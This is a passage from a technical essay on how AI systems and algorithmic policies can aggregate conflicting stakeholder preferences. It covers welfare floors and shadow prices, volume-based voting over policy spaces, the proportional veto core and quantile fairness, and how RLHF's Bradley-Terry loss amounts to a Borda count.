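The worst case can still help in choosing between welfare functions. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) extends the analysis to the p-means with p below 1, and also bounds how far the lowest return falls short of the best possible minimum. Ignoring constant factors, the guaranteed share of the best total is n^(−(1−p)/(2−p)), and the guaranteed share of the best minimum is n^(−1/(1−p)). With 100 people, Nash welfare (p = 0) guarantees about a tenth of the best total and a hundredth of the best minimum. Moving to p = −1 cuts the guaranteed share of the total by about half, to 1/22, but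 raises the guaranteed share of the minimum tenfold, to a tenth.

All these percentages depend on where the zero point for returns is set. If we add 20 to everyone's returns in the example, maximising the minimum still selects the same lottery and loses 1.5 points, but the price of fairness falls from 8.3% to 1.9%. The percentage is therefore of little use unless the zero point is meaningful.

### The impact of a model

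A developer adjusts a language model's parameters, which affect people's welfare in complicated ways. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by describing a model in terms of what it delivers rather than its parameters.

They describe any response to a prompt by k features, such as how detailed it is or how many warnings it contains. Stakeholder i has a list of weights θᵢ, one for each feature, and i's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. A query z is a prompt with two candidate responses, and α_z is the list of the first response's features minus the second's. Getting the first response instead of the second is worth θᵢ·α_z to stakeholder i, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

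If the model picks the first response with probability P_z, then i gains (P_z − ½)(θᵢ·α_z) compared with a coin toss between the two. Stakeholder i's welfare is the average of this gain over the queries that the model will face. Since θᵢ is the same for every query, it can be taken outside the average:

Uᵢ = θᵢ·ψ, where ψ is the average of (P_z − ½)α_z.

The vector ψ is the model's impact. It lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than coin-tossing would, and it is all we need to know about the model to calculate everyone's welfare.

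For example, suppose two queries are equally common. In one, the first response has 2 more units of detail than the second. In the other, the first response has 2 more units of warnings. A model that always picks the more detailed response, and picks the response with more warnings 75% of the time, has an impact of 0.5 on detail and 0.25 on warnings. A user with a weight of 3 on detail and −2 on warnings gets 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.

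The possible impacts form a convex polytope. On each query, P_z − ½ can take any value from −½ to ½, so the query contributes a line segment. Adding up finitely many segments gives a convex shape with flat sides, which in the example is a square. The shape is symmetric about zero because a model that reverses all its choices has the opposite impact.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reach every point inside the polytope, even though it has only k parameters and its choice probabilities must follow the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model. Each interior point corresponds to exactly one setting of the parameters, apart from changes that affect no query. The corners require certainty on every query, which a model can approach by making its parameters very large.

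Maximising total welfare is therefore a linear problem over a polytope, as in an MDP, but the polytope has k dimensions instead of one per state-action pair. Zero welfare is what a person would get if the system tossed a coin, so a person with negative welfare would do better under the coin toss.

### Welfare floors and their shadow prices

A welfare floor requires person i's welfare to be at least bᵢ. Because welfare is linear in the impact, each floor cuts off part of the polytope along a flat plane, and what remains is still a polytope. The designer then looks for the highest total welfare within that remaining polytope.

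The theory of linear programming gives each floor a multiplier ηᵢ, which is never negative. If wᵢ is person i's original weight in the total, the best policy that respects the floors also maximises

Σᵢ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)Uᵢ.

This is an ordinary weighted sum that gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below their floors. The multiplier ηᵢ is also the floor's shadow price, meaning that a slight increase in person i's floor lowers the best achievable total by ηᵢ per unit.

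The same reasoning works for Ana, Ben and Chloe, since their returns are linear in the probabilities of A, B and C. Suppose we guarantee Chloe an expected return of 4. Moving probability from A to C gives her 8 for every 2 lost from the total, or 0.25 lost per unit she gains. Moving it from A to B gives her 3 for every 1 lost, or 0.33 per unit. Playing A and C half the time each therefore gets her to 4 with the smallest loss, reducing the total from 18 to 17. Each further unit for Chloe lowers the total by another 0.25.

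Her extra weight is therefore 0.25. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.25, A and C both score 18 and B scores 17.75, so A and C are the policies worth mixing. The floor is still needed to determine the proportions. A developer who trained on the reweighted sum without the floor could end up with A every time, which still leaves Chloe with nothing.

Protecting the worst-off reduces total welfare more steeply as more floors bind. Suppose everyone has the same floor and we raise it. Up to 5⅓, only Chloe's floor binds, and each unit reduces total welfare by 0.25. Beyond that, taking more from A would push Ben below his own floor, so the system has to start using B. Each unit then reduces total welfare by 1, and the extra weights are 0.5 for Ben and 0.5 for Chloe. No policy can give everyone more than 5.5. In general, as a floor rises, the welfare lost by raising it another unit never falls.

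Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors. One is zero, so that nobody does worse than under coin-tossing. Another lets each person fall below zero by at most a small fraction of the most they could gain. The strictest is the highest floor that everyone can have at once.

A floor of zero is always feasible because coin-tossing meets it, but it can rule out any gain in total welfare. If 99 people have identical preferences and one person has exactly the opposite ones, any gain for the 99 is a loss for the one, so a floor of zero leaves all 100 people with no gain.

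### Who loses in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the framework to real people's choices in four settings. In the kidney data, respondents chose which of two patients should get a transplant, based on five features such as years waiting and life-years gained. In the food data, 19 stakeholders of 412 Food Rescue, a food charity, each made 45 choices between possible recipients. Moral Machine is a large online survey of trolley problems with 20 types of character. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared language-model responses, and the analysis uses data from 2,387 of them.

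The researchers fit a separate θᵢ to each person's choices, then calculate everyone's welfare under different policies, including the utilitarian policy, the policy RLHF produces, and random dictatorship. In this framework, RLHF acts like a system that answers each query as a randomly drawn annotator would. Random dictatorship picks a person at random and does what that person wants.

On Community Alignment, all three policies leave some annotators with negative welfare, and welfare varies widely between people. When choices are close to deterministic, random dictatorship spreads welfare the most evenly of the three in all four datasets. It also gives up a large part of the utilitarian total:

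| Dataset | Average share of people on the majority side of a choice | Total welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 70.5% | 41.8% |
| Food distribution | 76% | 31.0% |
| Community Alignment | 80% | 26.0% |
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% |

The loss is larger where majorities are smaller. This fits the theory, but there are only four datasets, and one of them has only 19 people.

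On Community Alignment, a welfare floor removes the tail of harmed people by keeping everyone at or above the chosen level, but it also lowers average welfare. As the floor rises towards zero, more people sit exactly on it and average welfare falls further.

Most of this welfare loss comes from protecting a small number of people. To find them, the researchers remove one person at a time, recompute the policy and record how everyone else's welfare changes. Removing someone changes little unless their floor binds. In that case, the constraint goes too, and everyone else moves back towards the utilitarian optimum. The pattern is the same with a personal floor that lets each person fall below zero by at most 5% of the most they could gain.

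The evidence for the general pattern is stronger than the evidence about which people are responsible for it. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's comparisons into random halves and estimated these effects separately from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for the kidney data, but only 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for Moral Machine. The fitted preferences for Moral Machine predicted only 60% of people's held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who set individual floors from data like these would sometimes protect people from harms that were only estimation errors.

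The assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features seems to matter less. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for the kidney dataset, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. If people's utilities included the squared terms, a utilitarian policy that ignored them would lose 1.1% of total welfare for kidneys and at most 4.0% in any of the four datasets.

### When randomising improves the trade-off

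Without lotteries, only C gives Chloe a return of at least 4, and its total is 16. The lottery between A and C has a total of 17, so randomising halves the total welfare lost by protecting her. Randomising would not help with a floor of 0, which A already meets, or a floor of 8, which only C can meet. Lotteries help when the floor lies between the returns that deterministic policies provide. However, they protect Chloe only on average. If she had to get at least 4 every time, the system could never play A, and C would be the only choice.

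*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question for decisions such as loans, where a lender's profit competes with fairness between groups of applicants. A standard lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above a threshold. The alternative is for the probability of approval to rise smoothly with the prediction, so applicants near the threshold face a lottery.

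They consider two fairness goals. If the goal is to make the groups' average welfare as equal as possible, their theory predicts that randomising helps when the lender gains far more from a good loan than it loses from a bad one. When the gain and the loss are similar, randomising makes no difference. If the goal is to raise the welfare of the worst-off group, randomising is also predicted to help, but only if the gain is much larger than the loss and the lender's interests conflict with those of at least one group.

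The researchers tested this on five datasets about credit, hiring and the treatment of sepsis. They scored each type of policy from 0 to 1 by how much of the range between the worst and the ideal combinations of profit and fairness it covers. These are the scores on held-out data when the goal is equality between groups:

| Dataset | Same rule for all groups: threshold | Same rule: randomised | Separate rules by group: threshold | Separate rules: randomised |
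|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

When the same rule applies to everyone, randomising helps a lot in three datasets and hardly at all in the other two. When the goal is to help the worst-off group, randomising never changes the score by more than 0.02. Separate thresholds for each group improve the scores much more than randomising a shared rule, but they require the lender to use characteristics such as sex, which may be illegal or widely seen as unfair. Randomising is therefore most useful to a decision-maker who cannot treat groups differently.

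Randomisation has a procedural drawback, because two people with the same prediction can get different decisions. Gupta and colleagues recommend that institutions explain and audit any randomisation, and suggest using it only when the prediction is very uncertain.

### Is the loss justified?

Someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has a principled objection to floors. With a floor of 4 for Chloe, the rule ranks the coin toss between A and C above C for certain, because the toss has a higher total, and ranks C above A, because A breaks the floor. It therefore ranks a lottery above both of its possible outcomes, which violates expected utility theory. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify maximising a weighted sum, but his weights are fixed, while the extra weights that floors create change with the available options. Defenders of floors must argue, as defenders of fair lotteries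 do, that the collective ranking need not obey expected utility theory.

Another objection, from economics, is that the better way to help people is to maximise the total and then compensate those who lose. If Ana and Ben could transfer their returns, they could choose A, give Chloe 4 and keep 14 between them, compared with 13 under the coin toss. Bertsimas and colleagues (2012) accept that the sum is the right measure of efficiency when such payments are possible. But nobody can pay a patient in years of life, and a chatbot's users have no practical way to compensate one another for its answers.

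When compensation is impossible, the policy with the highest total welfare may never be adopted. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of American air traffic control. Delays cost airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had proposed many schedules that would minimise the total cost. Regulators implemented very few of them, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off than before. They conclude that any acceptable allocation has to give up some total welfare, a loss they call the price of fairness. This is a good argument for guaranteeing people at least what they already have, but it doesn't show that returns should be equal.

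Equality between groups is harder to defend than protection for the worst-off, because a policy can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off and helping nobody. It can also reduce profit much more. Using the German Credit dataset, with separate rules for each group, Gupta and colleagues found that a lender could aim to help the worst-off group and still keep about 98% of its maximum profit, but it kept less than 75% if it removed the gap entirely.

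The case of the 99 and the one is the most serious problem for floors, because a floor there gives one person with unusual preferences something close to a veto. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two ways to limit this. One is to cap how far the system may reduce everyone else's combined welfare to accommodate any one person. The other is to assume some public spirit, so that people must accept a loss if the gain to society is large enough. For example, moving from B to A lowers Chloe's return by 3 and raises the average return by a third of a point. She would have to accept the move only if we assumed that she gave the average at least nine times as much weight as her own return. That is a lot to assume, but much less public spirit would be enough in the case of the 99 and the one.

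How much total welfare to give up for fairness is partly a question of who decides. Gupta and colleagues argue that stakeholders should see the achievable trade-offs before anyone commits to a fairness principle, because the loss can depend heavily on which one they choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors has considerable power over the result. They add that developers who use RLHF already have this power, since they choose the annotators and so influence who is harmed.

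## Voting over the space of possible policies

Maximising a welfare function requires a common scale for different people's returns, whereas voting needs only each person's ranking of the options. An MDP has too many policies to list, so Alamdari and colleagues measure the space of policies instead of counting them. A stakeholder's rank for a policy is the share of that space made up of policies they like no better than that one.

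### Rank as a share of volume

The space is the occupancy polytope, whose points d record how often a policy π takes each action in each state over the long run. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ, later steps count for less in these frequencies, and the balance condition for each state s′ becomes

Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ)p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a)P(s′ | s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the chance of starting in s′. The conditions are linear with or without discounting, so the possible points form a convex solid with flat faces.

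Stakeholder i's return is the dot product ⟨d, Rᵢ⟩, which is linear in d. Policies that give i the same return therefore lie on a flat slice through the polytope, and the slices for different returns are parallel. Let Fᵢ(v) be the fraction of the polytope's volume where ⟨d, Rᵢ⟩ ≤ v. Then i's rank for π is Fᵢ(Jᵢ(π)), the probability that a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope is no better for i than π.

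Rescaling someone's rewards cannot change these ranks, because the slices stay where they are and only their labels change.

For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C, and each point is a lottery over the three. Put each person's returns on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier, and let m be the position of B. The share of the triangle with a return of at most v is v²/m when v is below m, and 1 − (1 − v)²/(1 − m) when it is above. B is at 0.5 for Ana, 0.75 for Ben and 0.375 for Chloe, which gives these ranks:

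| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |
| B | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 1.63 |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Equal chances of A, B and C | 50% | 45% | 53% | 1.48 |
| Nash lottery (40% A, 60% C) | 31% | 21% | 75% | 1.27 |
| 28% A, 45% B, 27% C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.51 |

Ana and Ben both order the options A-B-C, but B ranks higher among all possible policies for Ben, because it is closer to his best option. Volume therefore recovers some of the information lost in a ranking of three options, without comparing one person's scale with another's.

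### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group's power to block outcomes should match its size, so that 40% of the voters can veto 40% of the options. In the policy setting, a coalition T of the n stakeholders blocks a policy π if all its members prefer every policy in some set to π, and that set takes up at least 1 − |T|/n + ε of the policy space's volume. The small positive slack ε is needed because the space is continuous. The proportional veto core is the set of policies that no coalition blocks.

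Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* that this core is never empty. Their paper is about federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their private data, but the proof also applies to policy aggregation. In the proof, each person in turn deletes the part of the remaining space that they like least, with a volume of r = 1/n − ε/(n + 1). A small volume is left at the end.

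Suppose a coalition T blocked a policy π in the sliver because all its members prefer every policy in a set S to π. No member of T can have deleted any of S, since they would have deleted π first. All their deletions therefore fell outside S, where there is room for at most |T|/n − ε. But their deletions total |T|/n − |T|ε/(n + 1), which is more. So no coalition can block π.

In the occupancy polytope, each deletion adds one linear constraint, a minimum return for the person whose turn it is. A binary search finds the right minimum by estimating the volume that each candidate minimum would cut off, which a randomised method can do in polynomial time. From the policies that remain, the algorithm picks the one with the highest total return. The result is Pareto optimal because any policy that improved one person's return without lowering anyone else's would also meet the constraints and have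 a higher total.

The order of the turns can matter a lot. If Ana deletes first, then Ben, then Chloe, and ε is close to zero, the process ends at about 94% B and 6% C. If Ana and Ben swap places, it ends at about 59% A and 41% C. Ana and Ben dislike many of the same lotteries, so whichever of them goes second can use their whole deletion on better lotteries, because the worst are already gone. Both results are in the core, but a designer who sets the order is choosing between them. Veto by consumption, a later method, avoids this by having everyone delete at the same time and at the same speed.

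The core protects large groups better than small ones. A person acting alone is guaranteed only a policy at least as good for them as about 1/n of all policies, while a group of 70% with identical preferences is guaranteed one at least as good for them as about 70%. Chaudhury and colleagues show that the group's guarantee weakens only gradually as its members' preferences become less alike. In the earlier example, 99 people had the same preferences and one had exactly the opposite ones, and a welfare floor of zero ruled out any gain for the 99. The veto core gives the 99 a policy at about their 99th percentile, which is at about the first percentile for the other person.

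### Quantile fairness

*Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) introduced another standard for dividing goods that cannot be split, which is whether each person likes their bundle at least as much as a random one with probability q. Applied to policies, π is q-quantile fair if Fᵢ(Jᵢ(π)) ≥ q for every stakeholder i. Alamdari and colleagues also describe such a policy as in everyone's "top q-fraction", which is ambiguous. By their formula, a 0.9-quantile fair policy is at least as good as 90% of policies for each stakeholder, so it is in everyone's top tenth.

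We can always achieve a q of at least 1/e, or about 36.8%, however many stakeholders there are, by choosing the centroid (the centre of mass) of the occupancy polytope, which is itself a policy. In 1960 the mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body in k dimensions leaves at least (k/(k + 1))ᵏ of the volume on each side. This share is 4/9 in two dimensions and falls towards 1/e as k grows. Each stakeholder's slice through the centroid therefore has at least 1/e of the volume on its worse side, which gives that stakeholder a rank of at least 1/e.

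Babichenko and colleagues suggest treating quantiles as veto lists of equal length. If 100 people could each veto any 1% of the policies, together they could eliminate all of them. But a stakeholder whose returns are linear, and who vetoes their least preferred policies, removes part of the polytope with a single flat cut. If that part has less than 1/e (about 37%) of the volume, it can't contain the centroid. A million stakeholders could therefore each veto 36% of all policies, and the centroid would still remain.

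No larger guarantee is possible in general. Suppose there is one state with ℓ actions and ℓ stakeholders, and each stakeholder dislikes a different action and is indifferent among the rest. Any policy must give some action a probability of at least 1/ℓ. The person who dislikes that action then has a rank of at most ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which is exactly Grünbaum's bound for a polytope of this dimension. (The paper's printed example has each stakeholder *like* one action, but under its own definition an equal mix would then give everyone about 63% when ℓ is large. The argument works once the preferences are reversed.)

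This worst case requires an unusual shape. *An improved stability result for Grünbaum's inequality* (2024) cites a proof from 2000 that bodies close to the bound are nearly cones. Triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues are cones in this sense. If every state has two actions and the actions do not affect which state comes next, the polytope is a box. Any cut through the centre of a box halves it, so the centroid gives everyone a rank of 50%.

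Alamdari and colleagues note that 1/e is twice the best figure then known for indivisible goods, 1/(2e), which also depended on an unproved conjecture about families of sets. In *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible*, Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026) have since reached 1/e for indivisible goods too, but they still assume the conjecture. The remaining advantage of policies is that they can be averaged, so the proof can use the centroid instead of the conjecture.

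The centroid does not depend on the stakeholders' objectives, so it is only a fallback. The algorithm uses binary search to find the highest achievable q. For each candidate q, it finds each stakeholder's return vᵢ at which Fᵢ(vᵢ) = q, then uses a linear programme to check whether any policy gives every stakeholder at least their vᵢ. If one does, it tries a higher q; otherwise, it tries a lower one.

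For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the centroid is an equal chance of A, B and C. Grünbaum's inequality guarantees everyone a rank of at least 4/9, and the lowest is Ben's, at 45%. The best achievable q is about 0.50, which comes from playing A 28% of the time, B 45% and C 27%, with expected returns of 7.0, 6.5 and 3.5.

This policy is not in the proportional veto core. Two people out of three can block a policy if they both prefer a little over a third of the triangle to it, and Ana and Ben both prefer about 45% to this one. B is in the core, although Chloe's rank for it is only 37.5%. The two standards disagree because quantile fairness does not depend on how many people share a view. In the case of the 99 and the one, it selects the median policy, as it would with one person on each side. That seems right if the stakeholders are groups with an equal claim, such as the parties to a treaty, but it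 is much harder to justify if they are individual users.

### Approval and Borda

Other voting rules count support instead of guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Under α-approval, a stakeholder approves a policy if their rank for it is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. When α = 1, stakeholders approve only policies that are optimal for them, so the rule is plurality voting.

Finding the plurality winner, or even a reasonable approximation, is intractable in general. To prove this, Alamdari and colleagues turn a network into an MDP. Each point in the network becomes a stakeholder, and each link becomes a state in which the system must favour one of the two stakeholders it joins. A policy is optimal for a stakeholder only if it favours them at all their links, so it cannot be optimal for two linked stakeholders. The largest group that one policy can fully satisfy is therefore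 the largest set of points with no links between them, which is known to be hard to find. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fraction 1/n^(1/2−ε) of the best plurality score, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1.

Finding the winner remains NP-hard when α is above 7/8. It is easy when α is at most 1/e, because everyone approves the centroid. The paper leaves the range in between open.

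Worst-case hardness does not rule out practical solutions. A mixed-integer linear programme, which allows some variables to take only whole-number values, can express α-approval directly. Normalise returns to run from 0 to 1, and give each stakeholder a variable aᵢ that is either 0 or 1. The programme maximises the sum of the aᵢ subject to

aᵢ · Fᵢ⁻¹(α) ≤ ⟨d, Rᵢ⟩,

where Fᵢ⁻¹(α) is the return at which i's rank reaches α. Setting aᵢ = 1 is possible only if i approves the policy. There is one such variable per person, and commercial solvers can often handle problems of this kind.

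**Borda** chooses the policy π that maximises the sum of everyone's ranks, Σᵢ Fᵢ(Jᵢ(π)). A similar programme divides each person's returns into steps and adds the increase in rank for every step the policy reaches. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the exact problem is intractable, but this is an open question.

For each stakeholder, the density of policies rises with return up to a peak and then falls, so Fᵢ is concave above that peak. If the best policy gives everyone a return above their peak, convex optimisation can find it quickly.

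The Borda winner can lie outside the concave region. In the example, the winner is A, which scores 2 out of a possible 3 even though Chloe ranks nothing below it. Each person's peak is at their return from B, and B is the only policy that gives all three people at least their peak return. A search restricted to the concave region would therefore select B, which scores only 1.63.

Quantile fairness guarantees a minimum Borda score. If a policy is q-quantile fair, each of its n ranks is at least q, so its Borda score is at least qn. No policy can score more than n, so a q-quantile fair policy achieves at least a fraction q of the best possible score. In the example, the fairest policy scores 1.51, or 75% of the best, compared with the guaranteed 50%. A high Borda score doesn't guarantee quantile fairness, since even the policy with the highest score can leave someone with a rank of zero.

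### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated monitoring problem. An inspector watches five warehouses, each of which is normal, at risk or having an incident, so there are 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step the inspector can visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. Unvisited warehouses tend to deteriorate. Each stakeholder receives a penalty of 1 for every visit and a much larger penalty for an incident at any unvisited warehouse they care about.

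In one scenario, five stakeholders each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten each care about a random subset of the warehouses. The researchers ran ten random instances of each scenario. They estimated volumes by sampling 500,000 policies and fitting a smooth curve to each stakeholder's returns.

The results use returns rescaled from 0 to 1 for each person. A Gini index of 0 means everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare here is the geometric mean.

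| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | **0.536** | 0.103 | **0.680** |
| Max-quantile | **0.019** | **0.536** | **0.063** | 0.647 |

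Max-quantile, the rule that maximises q, produces the most equal outcomes in both scenarios. With ten people, it has the lowest Nash welfare of the four voting rules, 0.647 compared with 0.680 for Borda. The standard errors are about 0.02 to 0.03, so ten instances are too few to be confident that the difference is real.

The poor results for the two welfare functions confirm that such functions are sensitive to arbitrary scales, but they don't show that voting beats a welfare function applied to rescaled returns. The researchers multiplied each stakeholder's incident penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of stakeholders, so with ten people one person's penalties could count for 40 times as much as another's. The welfare functions used these unequal numbers, but the scores came from returns rescaled to a common scale. The experiment included no welfare function that used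 the rescaled returns. One that maximised their product would come top in both Nash columns by definition.

Some of Borda's apparent fairness may come from the concave shortcut that the experiment used to compute it. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, this shortcut replaces an outcome that gives Chloe nothing with a compromise.

All the rules ran in under ten minutes per instance, and sampling the policies took less than two hours on 20 parallel processes.

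### What the volume depends on

Ranks by volume do not depend on the scale of anyone's rewards, but they do depend on someone's choice of which policies the space contains and how much volume each kind of policy takes up.

Suppose an engineer replaces action A with two actions, A₁ and A₂, that each have the same effects as A. The available outcomes don't change, but the triangle becomes a tetrahedron in which lotteries that favour A make up a larger share of the space. The highest achievable q is still about 0.50, but the policy that achieves it shifts from 28% A, 45% B and 27% C to 47% A, 33% B and 20% C. Chloe's expected return falls from 3.5 to 2.6. Adding up rewards, despite its many faults, isn't affected by duplicating an action.

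Bad policies also affect the result. In the section on welfare functions, adding an option D that is worse than C for everyone changed the winner under 0-to-1 rescaling. D gives Ana and Ben −10 each and Chloe 0. Adding it here makes the best policy about 37% A, 9% B and 54% C. Ana's expected return falls from 7.0 to 6.5 and Ben's from 6.5 to 5.7, while Chloe's rises to 4.6. Ana and Ben now rank even C above more than half of all policies, so the rule treats them as easily satisfied.

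At the same time, the quantile guarantee rises from 50% to 88%, even though two of the three people are worse off. A high quantile therefore means little if most policies are terrible, as they are in many realistic problems. For example, a traffic controller that beats 99% of random ways of switching the lights may still be very bad.

I think it is fair to say that every fairness standard needs a benchmark, and that "better than most of what the system could do" is easier to explain to people than a ratio of utilities. But these are reasons to choose the benchmark carefully, and the uniform distribution over the polytope is only a default.

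Computation also limits these methods. Alamdari and colleagues say theirs need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of stakeholders, states and actions, and generating language involves far more states than that. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, treat writing as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. With ten candidate tokens at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. Their exact method for finding a fair lottery over texts takes time proportional to the number of texts, and they tested its fairness on a tree with three choices at each of four steps, or 81 texts. To write a single longer statement, they search only part of the tree.

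Chaudhury and colleagues faced the same problem with neural networks. They train an ordinary shared model, generate variants by moving it in the direction each party prefers, and apply the vetoes to that finite set. In one test with 100 parties and an image-recognition task, every party ranked the chosen model at or above the 95th percentile of the set, compared with the 88th for standard training. These percentiles cover only the sampled models and don't account for any better models that the sampling missed.

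### Common ground in open-ended text

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find one statement that a divided population can accept. It replaces volume with a chosen probability distribution over statements, so a coalition's veto power depends on how likely the distribution is to produce the statements the coalition prefers. The distribution can be the output of a language model, in which case gibberish has almost no weight because the model almost never writes it.

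The algorithm draws a number of statements from the model, then repeatedly picks a person at random and deletes the remaining statement that this person likes least, until one statement is left. With high probability, that statement is in the proportional veto core for the whole population and the model's whole distribution of statements, with slack ε. The number of statements and votes required grows roughly as 1/ε² and does not depend on population size. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

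The formula's constants are large, however, so a slack of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to find the worst of them all. People can instead compare statements two at a time, but that multiplies the number of questions.

The researchers therefore tested much smaller samples. For each of six political topics, they had GPT-5-mini write 100 statements and rank them on behalf of 100 fictional people. Each voting rule saw only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. They scored the winner by its critical ε, the smallest slack that puts it in the core for all 100 people and statements, so lower is better. These are the averages for two of the topics:

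| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze (a majority-based rule) | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0063 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

Unsurprisingly, a veto rule does best on a test of veto power. It is more useful to know that 20 people and 20 statements were enough, and that plurality did worse than picking a statement at random on all six topics. Plurality selects the largest faction's favourite statement, even if many other people strongly oppose it.

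Asking a language model to write a compromise directly also worked fairly well for the general population, but much less well when all the fictional voters were conservatives. On abortion, compromises from a model given the 20 statements had an average critical ε of 0.23, worse than 0.18 for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the voters instead reduced this to 0.11, while veto by consumption scored 0.001. A language model simulated every voter, so the experiment doesn't show whether real conservatives would have agreed with these rankings.

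The outcome now depends on the choice of distribution, as a welfare function's outcome depends on the choice of scale. Chooi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. A small minority can then veto the insult, because nearly everything else the model writes is better for them. But if the model wrote insults half the time, it would take about half the population to be sure of blocking them. They suggest using a model without political fine-tuning, or drawing a random member of the population and prompting the model to write from that person's point of view. The second option ties the benchmark to the people affected, though it still relies on the model's prediction of what each of them would say.

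## What training on pooled comparisons aggregates

RLHF fits one reward model to the pooled comparisons of many annotators, so it aggregates their preferences by default. Under idealised conditions, we can identify exactly which aggregation rule it uses.

### From the Bradley-Terry loss to the Borda count

Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Each time an annotator prefers response y to response y′, training adds a loss of

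−log σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

which is close to zero when y's reward is far above that of y′ and large when it is far below. Developers look for the rewards with the lowest total loss.

To isolate the aggregation, Halpern and colleagues take a single prompt, assume unlimited comparisons, and allow each response to have any reward at all. Annotators see random pairs of candidate responses, and P(y ≻ y′) is the share who prefer y to y′. If we raise r(y) slightly, the expected loss changes in proportion to the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − P(y ≻ y′) over the candidates y′. At the minimum this average is zero, so

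average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average of P(y ≻ y′).

The right-hand side is the share of y's comparisons that y wins. If all responses are equally likely to appear, this share ranks them as the Borda count does. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo published this equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The result also holds if developers penalize large rewards, which they may need to do to keep the rewards finite.

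If Ana, Ben and Chloe are the annotators, A wins two thirds of its comparisons, B half and C a third. The fitted rewards for A, B and C are about 0.47, 0 and −0.47. Training therefore favours A, even though A gives Chloe nothing.

### Compromises, majorities and cycles

Suppose ten annotators compare three answers to a political question. X takes a side, Y sets out both sides, and Z is vague. Six annotators rank them X-Y-Z and four rank them Y-Z-X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two, Y wins 70% and Z wins 20%. If we set X's reward to 0, Y's is 0.31 and Z's is −1.24.

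Y gets the highest reward even though six of the ten annotators prefer X. The Borda count favours responses that do reasonably well against most alternatives, and nobody ranks Y last. More annotators rank X first, but four rank it last. The Borda count is a sensible way to choose one answer for people who disagree, though critics object that it rewards blandness.

Training on pooled comparisons does not reliably protect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company training a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% each gain 20, showing it would raise average utility by 3.2 units but lose four out of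 five comparisons. If users instead gave numerical ratings that reflected their utilities on a common scale, fitting the reward by least squares would recover the average utility, but this requires solving the earlier problem of finding a common scale.

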